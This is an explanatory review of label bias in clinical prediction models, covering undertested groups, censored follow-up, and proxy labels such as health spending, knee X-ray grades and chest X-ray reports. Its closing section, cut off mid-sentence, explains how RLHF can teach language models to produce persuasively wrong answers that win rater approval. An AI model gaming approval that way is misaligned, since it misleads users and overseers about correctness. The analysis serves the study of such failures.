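Dividing by c(x) helped little, and most of the gain came from accounting for the missing record. With logistic regression, the full correction did about as well for kidney disease and anaemia as training on the blood tests. With boosting, it recovered about 60% of the loss for anaemia but produced no clear gain for diabetes.

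These figures make the correction look more useful than it is, because Jeong and colleagues estimated c(x) from the blood tests, and a developer who had all those results could train on them directly. A developer is more likely to have blood tests for only some people, so the researchers repeated the comparison with results for a random 10% of the training participants. The correction combined these results with everyone's diagnosis codes, while direct training used only the 10%.

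| Logistic regression, blood tests for 10% | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses with the full correction | 16.4 | 15.2 | 61.6 |
| Trained directly on the blood tests | 16.8 | 14.2 | 66.1 |

Direct training was better than the correction for anaemia, and the differences for diabetes and kidney disease could be due to chance. The kidney disease result is surprising because the direct model had only about 50 unrecorded cases to learn from. A developer who can test a random sample should probably start by training on it and use the correction as a comparison. For a disease as rare as porphyria, however, even a large random sample might contain no cases.

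### When doctors test some groups less

A label can also be missing because nobody ordered the test. Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for when doctors test some groups more often than others and untested patients count as negative in the data. They distinguish this from undertesting, where patients in one group are less likely to get a test than patients in another group with the same risk. If doctors test 30% of the patients in each of two groups, but the second group is much sicker, then the second group is undertested even though there is no disparate censorship.

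The distinction matters when auditing a dataset because true risks are harder to measure than testing rates. Chang and colleagues suggest first checking whether the inputs differ between the groups. If they do, a threshold test can estimate the risk at which doctors order a test for each group, using the group's testing rate and the share of its tests that are positive. A higher threshold for the higher-risk group is a warning sign of undertesting. If the disease itself presents differently in the two groups, they regard detecting undertesting as an unsolved problem.

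*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) presents a correction for undertesting. One alternative is to train only on tested patients, whose labels are correct if the test is accurate, but the model then has few examples of the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. Statisticians often compensate by giving those examples more weight, so that a tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested counts as 100 people, but a few unusual patients can then dominate the result.

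Chang and Wiens instead use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses:

1. Train a disease model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested from their characteristics and group.
3. Label the tested patients with their real results, and give each untested patient the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.3, as a provisional label.
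4. Retrain the disease model on all these labels, with an additional penalty that depends on the chance of a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

For each patient, step 4 minimises

L(q, p) + q × L(r, p × t)

Here p is the disease model's new estimate, q is the label from step 3, t is the chance of a test, and r is 1 if the patient tested positive and 0 otherwise. L is the cross-entropy loss, a common measure of how far a predicted probability is from a label. The first term keeps the new estimate close to the label. For an untested patient, the second term lowers the estimate, and lowers it more if doctors usually test similar patients.

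For an untested patient with a provisional label of 30%, one round of step 4, considered alone, would lower the estimate to about 24% if the patient had a 90% chance of being tested, and to about 29% if the chance was 10%. Ordinary training on the recorded labels does the reverse, underestimating risk most where doctors test least. Lowering the scores of patients who are likely to be tested has the same effect on the ranking as raising everyone else's, but it may leave the scores too low to use as probabilities.

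In simulations with 20,000 training patients, the method narrowed the gap in the model's accuracy between the two groups more than the alternatives did, without lowering the overall AUROC. The results were similar for a sepsis task based on real hospital records, but the researchers simulated the decisions about whom to test because they needed to know the untested patients' true labels. The experiments therefore show that the method can correct for a known pattern of undertesting, but not that it finds patients whom real doctors missed.

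The method cannot learn anything about patients who have no chance of a test. For them t is zero, so the second term is the same whatever the model predicts. The method also assumes that the inputs contain everything that affects both the disease and the decision to test, which is unlikely when the doctor can see the patient and act on signs that are missing from the inputs.

### Using what is known from outside the records

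When two patients have identical records, a doctor may test only the one who looks pale and in pain. Tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with the same records, so a model trained on test results will overestimate the risk of the untested ones. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) addresses this by adding an unobserved variable to the model to represent what only the doctor knows.

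In their model, a patient's risk is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs plus the unobserved part. The chance of a test rises with that risk, but it also depends on other things, such as screening policy or access to care. The test results alone leave many possibilities open. In principle, all the untested patients could have the disease, or none of them. Balachandar and colleagues narrow these possibilities with two constraints:

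- *Prevalence:* the share of the whole population that has the disease is known from another source.
- *Expertise:* at least one input affects testing only through the patient's risk. Their example is height and cancer. If doctors test tall people more often than short people with otherwise similar records, the model concludes that tall people are at higher risk.

In a simplified version of the model, fixing one unknown value provably does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise, and usually makes them more precise. In 200 simulated datasets, either constraint also generally brought the estimates closer to the true values.

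They also applied the model to 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under, using seven inputs to estimate the risk of breast cancer. Women this young rarely have mammograms, so those who do may differ from the rest in ways the data do not record. The estimated risks predicted cancer diagnoses, and the estimated testing policy resembled the real public health policy. The results were less plausible without the prevalence constraint. The agreement with diagnoses and policy is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than testing the untested women would provide.

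The prevalence constraint requires an accurate prevalence figure. A figure based on recorded diagnoses omits the same cases that are missing from the labels. A single overall figure also doesn't show how the cases are distributed between groups. Suppose two equally large groups each have a recorded rate of 2%, and a survey finds that 8% of the whole population is ill. The true rate could be 8% in each group, or 4% in one and 12% in the other.

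The expertise constraint can help with this, but only if modelers know of an input that doctors weigh correctly. Chest pain would be a poor choice for heart attacks, because Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results suggest that doctors give it too much weight.

### Modelling the hidden course of kidney disease

None of these methods uses how advanced a disease was when doctors found it. In cancer research, late-stage diagnoses are a common sign that a group is waiting too long to be diagnosed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same information to correct a prediction model for chronic kidney disease.

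They use a hidden Markov model, which describes something that moves through stages nobody observes directly. In each six-month period a person has no kidney disease, early disease or late disease. People can move from no disease to early disease and from early to late, but never back. The chance of moving depends on the current stage and not on how long the person has been in it. In each period the records show one of four things: no test, a negative test, a diagnosis at the early stage or a diagnosis at the late stage. The chance of a test depends on the person's stage and on characteristics such as diabetes.

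Developers can infer how often each group is tested from the share of its cases diagnosed at an early stage, as long as the disease progresses equally fast in both groups. In the researchers' simulation, early disease had a 10% chance of becoming late disease between periods in both groups. People with early disease had a 10% chance of being tested in each period in the well-tested group and a 5% chance in the other. With unlimited follow-up, doctors would catch about 53% of cases at the early stage in the well-tested group, but only 34% in the other.

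The corrected model predicts diagnoses rather than disease itself. It estimates whether a person would be diagnosed within five years if doctors tested them as readily as people in a well-tested reference group. Diabetes, for example, damages the kidneys and also leads doctors to test kidney function more often. The correction is meant to remove the effect on testing while keeping the effect on the kidneys.

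After fitting the hidden Markov model, the researchers used it to relabel the data. Everyone in the reference group kept their original label, as did people outside it who already had a diagnosis. For each remaining person, the researchers estimated the chance of a diagnosis under the higher testing rate, then assigned a diagnosis at random with roughly that probability. They then trained an ordinary logistic regression on the new labels.

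To evaluate it, they divided the observed number of cases by the number the model expected. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 1.34 means 34% more cases than predicted. They ran the simulation 200 times with 50,000 patients, and then broke the method's assumptions one at a time. The ratios are for the less-tested group:

| Simulation | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions true | 1.34 | 1.02 |
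| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the less-tested group | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Many people already undiagnosed at the start | 1.25 | 1.01 |

The 1.02 comes from the study's abstract, but its detailed results give 1.01. When all the assumptions were true, leaving the group out of the ordinary model's inputs improved its ratio only to 1.30.

When disease progressed faster, the corrected model predicted too many cases, because more people reached the late stage before diagnosis and the method attributed this to less testing. Inaccurate tests caused larger errors. The method assumes that anyone who tests negative is healthy, so late disease found soon after a negative test counts as very fast progression. The estimated chance of progression was 65% per period, compared with a true chance of 10%. Even so, the corrected model's ratio was closer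 to 1 than the ordinary model's in every simulation.

The correction changed the predicted risks but hardly changed how people were ranked within each group. In the less-tested group, the AUROC was 0.70 or 0.71 for the ordinary, corrected and ideal models. A clinic that tests everyone above a fixed risk would therefore test more people from that group, but it would not get better at choosing which of them to test.

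### Applying the model to real records

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then used the records of 123,460 UK Biobank participants, 3,524 of whom were diagnosed with kidney disease within five years. People with diabetes had about 10 times the odds of a urine test in any six months, and people with high blood pressure had nearly 3 times the odds. Women had lower odds of a test than men, while non-white people and those in the most deprived areas had somewhat higher odds than others. Some of the groups that doctors tested least might have surprised a developer, as with anaemia in the same biobank.

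According to the fitted model, people with no disease or early disease had a 2.5% chance of being tested in six months, compared with 58% for those with late disease. Early disease took about four years to become late disease, and 58% of people who had the disease by the end of the five years had been diagnosed. The researchers point out that the four-year progression time and the share diagnosed both agree with other studies.

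The chosen reference group was white men from less deprived areas who had diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. In people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.55 with the ordinary model and 1.01 with the corrected one. Diabetes appeared to roughly double the odds of kidney disease in the ordinary model, but to raise them by only about half in the corrected one.

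The ratio of 1.01 is much weaker evidence than the simulation results, because the researchers knew the truth in the simulation, whereas the "observed" cases here included labels that the hidden Markov model had generated. The ratio shows that a logistic regression can reproduce those labels on average, which it would do even if they were wrong. UK Biobank measured kidney function in nearly everyone at enrolment, so comparing the results with those measurements would be a stricter test.

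Some of the labels may also be wrong. The researchers counted a normal urine test as proof that a person did not have kidney disease, but they note that a low eGFR, which is estimated from a blood test, can justify the diagnosis by itself. Three quarters of the diagnoses in their data were at stage 3, which doctors define by eGFR. Some people with normal urine tests may therefore have had the disease, and the method handled inaccurate tests worse than any other problem in the simulations.

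### Recording that changes over time

The kidney model also assumes that doctors' testing habits stay the same throughout the study, but they often change over longer periods. Doctors in UK Biobank's linked practices found diabetes faster in people who enrolled in 2010 than in those who enrolled in 2008. In Finnish primary care, recorded hypertension more than doubled in six years.

Using a single value of c, the share of cases that receive a code, gives wrong estimates when coding habits change. Suppose 10% of people have a disease throughout, but the share of cases with a code rises from 30% to 60%. The recorded rate then doubles from 3% to 6%. A developer who pools the years and divides by an average c of 0.45 would estimate that 6.7% of people were ill at the start and 13.3% at the end, and would wrongly conclude that the disease had become twice as common. Including the date among the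 inputs to c(x) can correct this, but only with independent measurements from both periods.

Incorrect labels, which machine-learning researchers call label noise, do not always change how a model ranks patients by risk. Chang and colleagues use a result showing that the ranking can stay the same if doctors never become more likely to miss a case as the patient's true risk rises. This condition may hold within each year but fail when the years are combined, because a high-risk patient from a year when doctors rarely tested may be more likely to go undiagnosed than a low-risk patient from a year when they tested often.

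The noise also changes as each patient's follow-up gets longer, because more of the late diagnoses are recorded before it ends. A dataset that combines patients with one year and ten years of follow-up therefore contains labels of very different quality, even if doctors' habits never change.

### Children too young to have a diagnosis

Short follow-up is a particular problem for conditions that doctors diagnose years after birth. Loh (2025), in *Limitations of Binary Classification for Long-Horizon Diagnosis Prediction*, studied 43,536 children born between 2014 and 2020 who were patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The average age at diagnosis was 3.8 years for autism and 6.2 years for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The records ended in June 2023, when children born in 2020 were at most three and a half, well below the usual age for an ADHD diagnosis.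 Other children had moved away or changed hospitals before reaching that age.

A yes/no model counts children with no recorded diagnosis as unaffected. It learns the chance that a child is diagnosed before the records end, which depends partly on how long the records last. A time-to-event model treats these children as censored, meaning only that they had no diagnosis when last seen. Loh favours a version that divides childhood into intervals and gives each child a probability of diagnosis in each interval, plus a probability of no diagnosis within the period studied. If a child is diagnosed at age four, training raises the probability of the interval containing that age. If a child was last seen at age three without a diagnosis, training raises the combined probability of all the later intervals and of no diagnosis.

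Loh compared the two approaches using records from before a fixed age, which was 15 months for autism and three years for ADHD. The comparison also covered two conditions that doctors usually diagnose earlier. The AUROCs below compare children who had a diagnosis by the given age with children who were still being followed at that age and had none:

| Condition and age | Average age at diagnosis | Time-to-event | Yes/no |
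|---|---|---|---|
| Autism by 5 | 3.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ADHD by 7 | 6.2 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent ear infections by 1 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Food allergy by 1 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The time-to-event model did much better than the yes/no model for autism and ADHD, where many children's records ended before the usual age of diagnosis. It had no advantage for the other two conditions. To check whether censoring was responsible, Loh cut off the ear infection records at about 14 months. This made the yes/no model worse but had little effect on the time-to-event model.

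An ordinary AUROC would have led a developer to choose the wrong model for ADHD, because the yes/no model scored 0.75 and the time-to-event model 0.64. This measure counts children who left early as unaffected, and the yes/no model had learned to give such children low scores. It had no direct information about how long a child would be followed, so it presumably relied on other patterns in the records. Removing children with less than five years of follow-up only reduced the problem, and the resulting model gave unreliable probabilities for children born in 2019 and 2020.

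The time-to-event model assumes that children who leave the data are as likely to get a later diagnosis as similar children who stay. This could be wrong if, for example, families move to be near a specialist autism clinic.

Even when that assumption is true, the method corrects for incomplete follow-up but not for late recognition. If nobody recognises a girl's autism until she is 12, a complete record still shows her as undiagnosed at five, and the model trains on that label. Loh acknowledges that boys may be more likely than girls to get an autism diagnosis, and that the choice of model cannot overcome a bias in who gets diagnosed.

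The same limit applied to the UK Biobank model trained on first anaemia diagnoses within five years. Jeong and colleagues adjusted it for people whose records ended early, but it still detected fewer existing cases than the model trained on blood tests.

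## Health spending and knee pain: replacing one label with another

Statistical corrections keep the recorded diagnosis as the label and adjust for what it misses. A developer can instead train the model on a different label. Most medical labels are proxy labels, which are recorded quantities that stand in for the one that matters. A diagnosis code stands in for disease, and health spending stands in for illness. Research on health spending and on knee pain has compared a proxy label with an alternative in the same patients.

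### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that the most expensive patients need the most help.

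The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

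Yet the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The bias came from using spending as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

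This is easy to miss in a quick look at the data, because average spending was higher for Black patients ($8,442 a year) than for White patients ($7,540). But Black patients also had more chronic conditions (1.9 on average, compared with 1.2), and the difference in spending was too small to match the difference in illness.

All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues instead suggest difficulties with transport or time off work, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor than when assigned to a white one.

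### What the new label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They measured illness by the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict.

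They also trained three new models with the same method but different labels. These models are a better guide to what relabelling can achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Training label | Black patients among those selected | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
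| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected with the new label accounted for about a quarter less of the total spending but 40% more of the chronic illness. The chronic-conditions label might be a reasonable choice even for a programme meant to save money, since better care is more likely to prevent an emergency than a planned operation.

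Doctors made little difference to the algorithm's selections. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' effect could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same.

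The health label counts chronic conditions diagnosed in the records, so if doctors miss more disease in Black patients, it still understates how ill those patients are. The programme is also based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which none of these comparisons tested.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares the cost and health labels using AEq, a measure based on how easily a model can learn about each group. Among patients with high predicted costs, AEq differed clearly between Black and white patients (by 0.47), but among those with many predicted chronic conditions, there was no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so the label that works best for selecting the sickest patients may not remove the bias in a programme for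 people at moderate risk.

### When an extra input makes a model worse

A developer who has only the proxy label can still choose the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that using every available input can be the wrong choice when the label is a biased proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, because training can give little or no weight to inputs that don't help.

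Suppose a clinic wants to know whose illness will flare up most often next year, but its records show only visits. Two patients each made four visits last year. One lives far away and comes only for flare-ups. The other lives nearby and comes for flare-ups and two routine visits a year. Both will have half as many flare-ups next year as they had last year.

| | Lives far away | Lives nearby |
|---|---|---|
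| Flare-ups last year | 4 | 2 |
| Routine visits last year | 0 | 2 |
| Flare-ups next year | 2 | 1 |
| Visits next year | 2 | 3 |
| Prediction from past visits | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction from past visits and distance | 2 | 3 |

If a model is trained on many such pairs, adding distance as an input lets it predict visits perfectly. But it now ranks the nearby patient first, although the distant patient will have twice as many flare-ups. Its mean squared error measured against flare-ups rises from 1.25 to 2.

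The theorem gives the general rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the existing inputs and Z the extra one, and let Ŷ be the prediction of Y′ from both X and Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first term minus the second measures how much Z improves predictions of the proxy, and is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among patients with the same X, higher predictions go with higher true outcomes. If higher predictions go with lower true outcomes, adding Z must increase the error. In the example, the change in error is 0.25 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.75.

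The rule does not justify removing inputs at random. If people who lived near the clinic were in fact much sicker, distance could improve the model. Extra inputs also generally help when the proxy differs from the truth only by random error. The rule is hard to apply because the last term contains the true outcome, which the developer usually lacks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried predicting reoffending with data on 25,918 felony arrests, but had to simulate who actually committed new crimes. Knowing that an arrest took place in a heavily policed area helped under some assumptions about crime there but not under others.

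Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check the result for health care because Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial dataset that resembles their patients' records. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model ranking patients with high expected needs above those with high expected costs, who were disproportionately white.

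Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model on can show which inputs to leave out.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

The cost algorithm used health spending in place of illness because spending is easier to count. For knee osteoarthritis, the usual measure of severity is a radiologist's judgement of an X-ray, graded from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. The grades match patients' pain poorly, and Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. This difference could come from stress or other factors outside the knee, or from damage that the scale does not capture.

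A 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses it as a case study because the study aimed to remedy a health disparity, whereas most fairness research looks for disparities that algorithms cause. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 patients, mainly to predict each patient's own pain score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on questions about activities such as straightening the knee. They also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other X-ray features, to guide it towards medically meaningful signs, so the new label did not entirely replace the old one.

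In 1,295 other patients, the researchers measured how far the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared knees of equal severity:

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33% to 56%) |

This comparison changes more than the label, because a radiologist chooses one of five grades while the network gives a continuous score. But the network still had more explanatory power when Pierson and colleagues grouped its scores into five categories that matched the grades in size.

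A more serious worry is that the network recognised patients' race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients. Its score also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had learned more than race, but race could still have contributed. The best evidence against this is a version trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned that they report more pain. It still reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Versions trained on diverse samples of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grades did, on average. The additional reduction may come from kinds of damage more common in Black patients, or partly from recognising race.

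The choice of measure could affect treatment. If surgeons required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify for surgery under the radiologists' grades and 22% under the network's scores. Pierson and colleagues describe this as speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would do well after surgery.

### Whether a patient's report is a better label

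A patient's report is probably the best label available if the purpose of treatment is to relieve pain, because nobody else can feel the pain. If the purpose is to measure joint damage, reported pain is another proxy, because it also depends on sleep, mood, other illnesses, painkillers and how the patient understands the questions. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Most of the variation was therefore due to causes that neither measure captured from the X-ray.

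Training on X-rays filters out some errors in patients' pain reports. If some people describe the same pain as worse than others do, and nothing in their X-rays distinguishes them, the network cannot learn the difference. It could still learn errors that correlate with something visible in the X-rays, such as body weight or a particular hospital's equipment. Pierson and colleagues looked for both and found no evidence of either.

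Among patients followed over time who began with the same pain score, those with worse network scores were more likely to be in severe pain later, with 1.5 times the odds for each standard deviation. The grades radiologists gave their knees also tended to worsen slightly more. This suggests that the network had found real damage, and not just a tendency to report pain, although the link with later grades was weak.

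Asking people about their pain more than once can reduce error from day-to-day variation. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) distinguished people who reported frequent knee pain when asked once from those who reported it on three occasions within two weeks. Researchers also asked every participant about pain, which matters because doctors' notes would contain reports only from people who sought help and whose doctors wrote down what they said.

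Patients' reports can also be used to check other labels. *Deep learning based phenotyping of medical images improves power for gene discovery* (2023) describes a network that detected knee osteoarthritis in scans as well as clinicians did. It found 1,931 more cases than the health records contained, an increase of 178%. People whom the network classified as cases reported more frequent, longer-lasting and more severe knee pain than the others, which suggests that the additional cases were not all false alarms.

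### Chest X-rays and the labels used for testing

Pain scores gave Pierson and colleagues a measure that did not depend on radiologists. Research on chest X-rays usually has no such measure, so researchers disagree about whether models work less well for some groups of patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American datasets totaling 707,626 images. Software labeled the images from radiologists' reports, using "no finding" when it found no disease in the report. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded disease that a model classified as "no finding".

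In the dataset from Boston, which had the most information about patients, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people with Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. The same groups had fewer errors of the opposite kind, finding disease in an image labelled healthy. If the labels or the models had merely been less reliable for these groups, both kinds of error should have increased. One of the three datasets instead showed more underdiagnosis in men and people over 80, but it came from a research hospital that selects its patients, and few of them were over 80.

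In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that these error rates cannot show whether a model is biased. If the models learned from radiologists who underdiagnose some groups, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had suggested, the test labels would contain the same mistakes, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

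Suppose 100 people in a group have a disease and radiologists missed 30 of them, all with mild signs. A biased model that copies the radiologists also misses those 30. They are labeled healthy in the test data, so the model's measured underdiagnosis rate is zero and it looks perfect. A better model that finds all 100 also has a measured rate of zero, but its 30 extra detections count as false alarms, so it seems to overdiagnose the group.

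Neither model in this example would produce the study's pattern of more underdiagnosis and fewer false alarms in under-served groups. Bernhardt and colleagues' other main objection fits that pattern better. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for everyone, but disease is less common in some groups, particularly the young. A model tends to give a healthier group lower disease scores, so with a shared threshold it will miss more of that group's sick people and raise fewer false alarms. In the Stanford dataset, 7% to 9% of images from women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women.

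But those percentages come from the disputed labels. The highest figure, 21%, is for younger Black women. They may have been healthier than white women of the same age (15%), or radiologists may have missed more of their disease. The labels cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticised the original analysis in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

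Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might be biased. They had also argued that a higher underdiagnosis rate harms a group even if lower prevalence causes it, because more of the group's sick members go without care. That is a good reason to worry about using such a model, but Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can correct for differences in prevalence by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data, whereas if the labels are wrong, somebody has to label the images again.

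### Newer tests with better labels

Researchers can avoid the problem of not knowing the correct labels by adding the errors themselves. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as healthy, trained models on the result and tested them on the correct labels. The harm depended on how easily a model could use the images to tell the groups apart. Where the AUROC for distinguishing them was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled group. As the groups became easier to distinguish, the mislabelled group's results got worse. The earlier calculation with two groups and a shared sign of disease gave the same result. The errors in this experiment were random, whereas radiologists may consistently miss a particular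 kind of case.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly answered the criticism about test labels. They tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and needs no separate disease labels. On 666 images that radiologists had labelled directly, it was about as accurate as three other radiologists, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs. CheXzero still learned from radiologists' judgements, which the reports contain.

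Radiologists who label an image without seeing the patient are also unlikely to be influenced by the patient's race. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to guess patients' race from X-rays, and the radiologists did little better than chance. But a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal representation identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed about equally often on images from different groups, and concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause of bias. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Radiologists who all learned to look for the same signs could all miss the same disease, much as the standard knee grades seem to leave out some causes of pain.

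Differences in prevalence probably do not explain every gap. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares groups by balanced error rate, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which does not depend directly on how common a disease is. The balanced error rate was higher in the age and sex groups with fewer images. Changing a model's decision threshold usually lowers one kind of error and raises the other, so a higher average suggests that the models were worse at recognising disease in these groups, provided that the labels were equally accurate across groups.

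A lack of data on race limits further tests. Of the five datasets that Yang and colleagues used, only the two from Boston and Stanford record race. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), an audit of how often models miss rare findings, could compare patients by race and insurance in the Boston data but not in the Vietnamese data, where radiologists had labelled the images directly.

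## Training AI systems on human judgments

A model trained on radiologists' labels can learn the mistakes that radiologists share. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants run a similar risk because they train these systems partly on people's opinions of the systems' answers. They want to know whether an answer is correct but record only whether a person approved of it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

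A language model first learns to predict text, and often then learns to copy demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written. Most developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The model answers many questions, and people (raters) score the answers or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts.
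3. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. The medical equivalents are the disease, the recorded diagnosis, and the output of a model trained on recorded diagnoses. Step 3 uses only the reward model's score.

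For step 2, developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [G(a) − G(b)]))

G is how good an answer is, and β is how consistently raters choose the better one. If β is 1 and a is one unit better than b, raters choose a 73% of the time. The formula therefore allows for raters who sometimes make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random.

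### Random and shared mistakes

Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of misjudging an ordinary answer, independently of the other raters. Another answer contains an invented quotation that 80% of raters believe. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong.

| Raters per answer | 1 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| Answer with the invented quotation | 80% | 94% | 99.96% |

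Adding more raters almost eliminates their random mistakes but makes the mistake they share nearly certain. Collecting one rating for each of many similar answers has much the same effect, because the reward model averages across those ratings.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a problem that most medical models do not have, because it changes the model's answers to win more approval, whereas predicting anaemia does not change a patient's blood. Suppose a model's answers are 60% correct, 35% plainly wrong and 5% persuasively wrong, and raters approve of 80%, 20% and 90% of these respectively. Developers usually reward approval but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training fully optimises this objective, it multiplies each share by e^(k × approval rate) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A weaker penalty makes k larger.

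| | Before training | Moderate training (k = 5) | Heavy training (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 86% | 7% |
| Persuasively wrong answers | 5% | 12% | 93% |
| Answers that raters approve of | 60% | 80% | 89% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve of | 29% | 78% | 90% |

Moderate training makes the model much more accurate, mainly by removing plainly wrong answers, but it also makes the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Heavy training ruins the model while its approval rate keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at approval would not notice.

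### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters are likely to make the same mistakes when none of them can see everything a system did. For example, a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in this situation.

They start from a known result. If raters see everything and choose according to the formula above, unlimited comparisons reveal G for every outcome, up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. If raters see only part of what happened, they have to guess the rest, and the comparisons reveal a different quantity:

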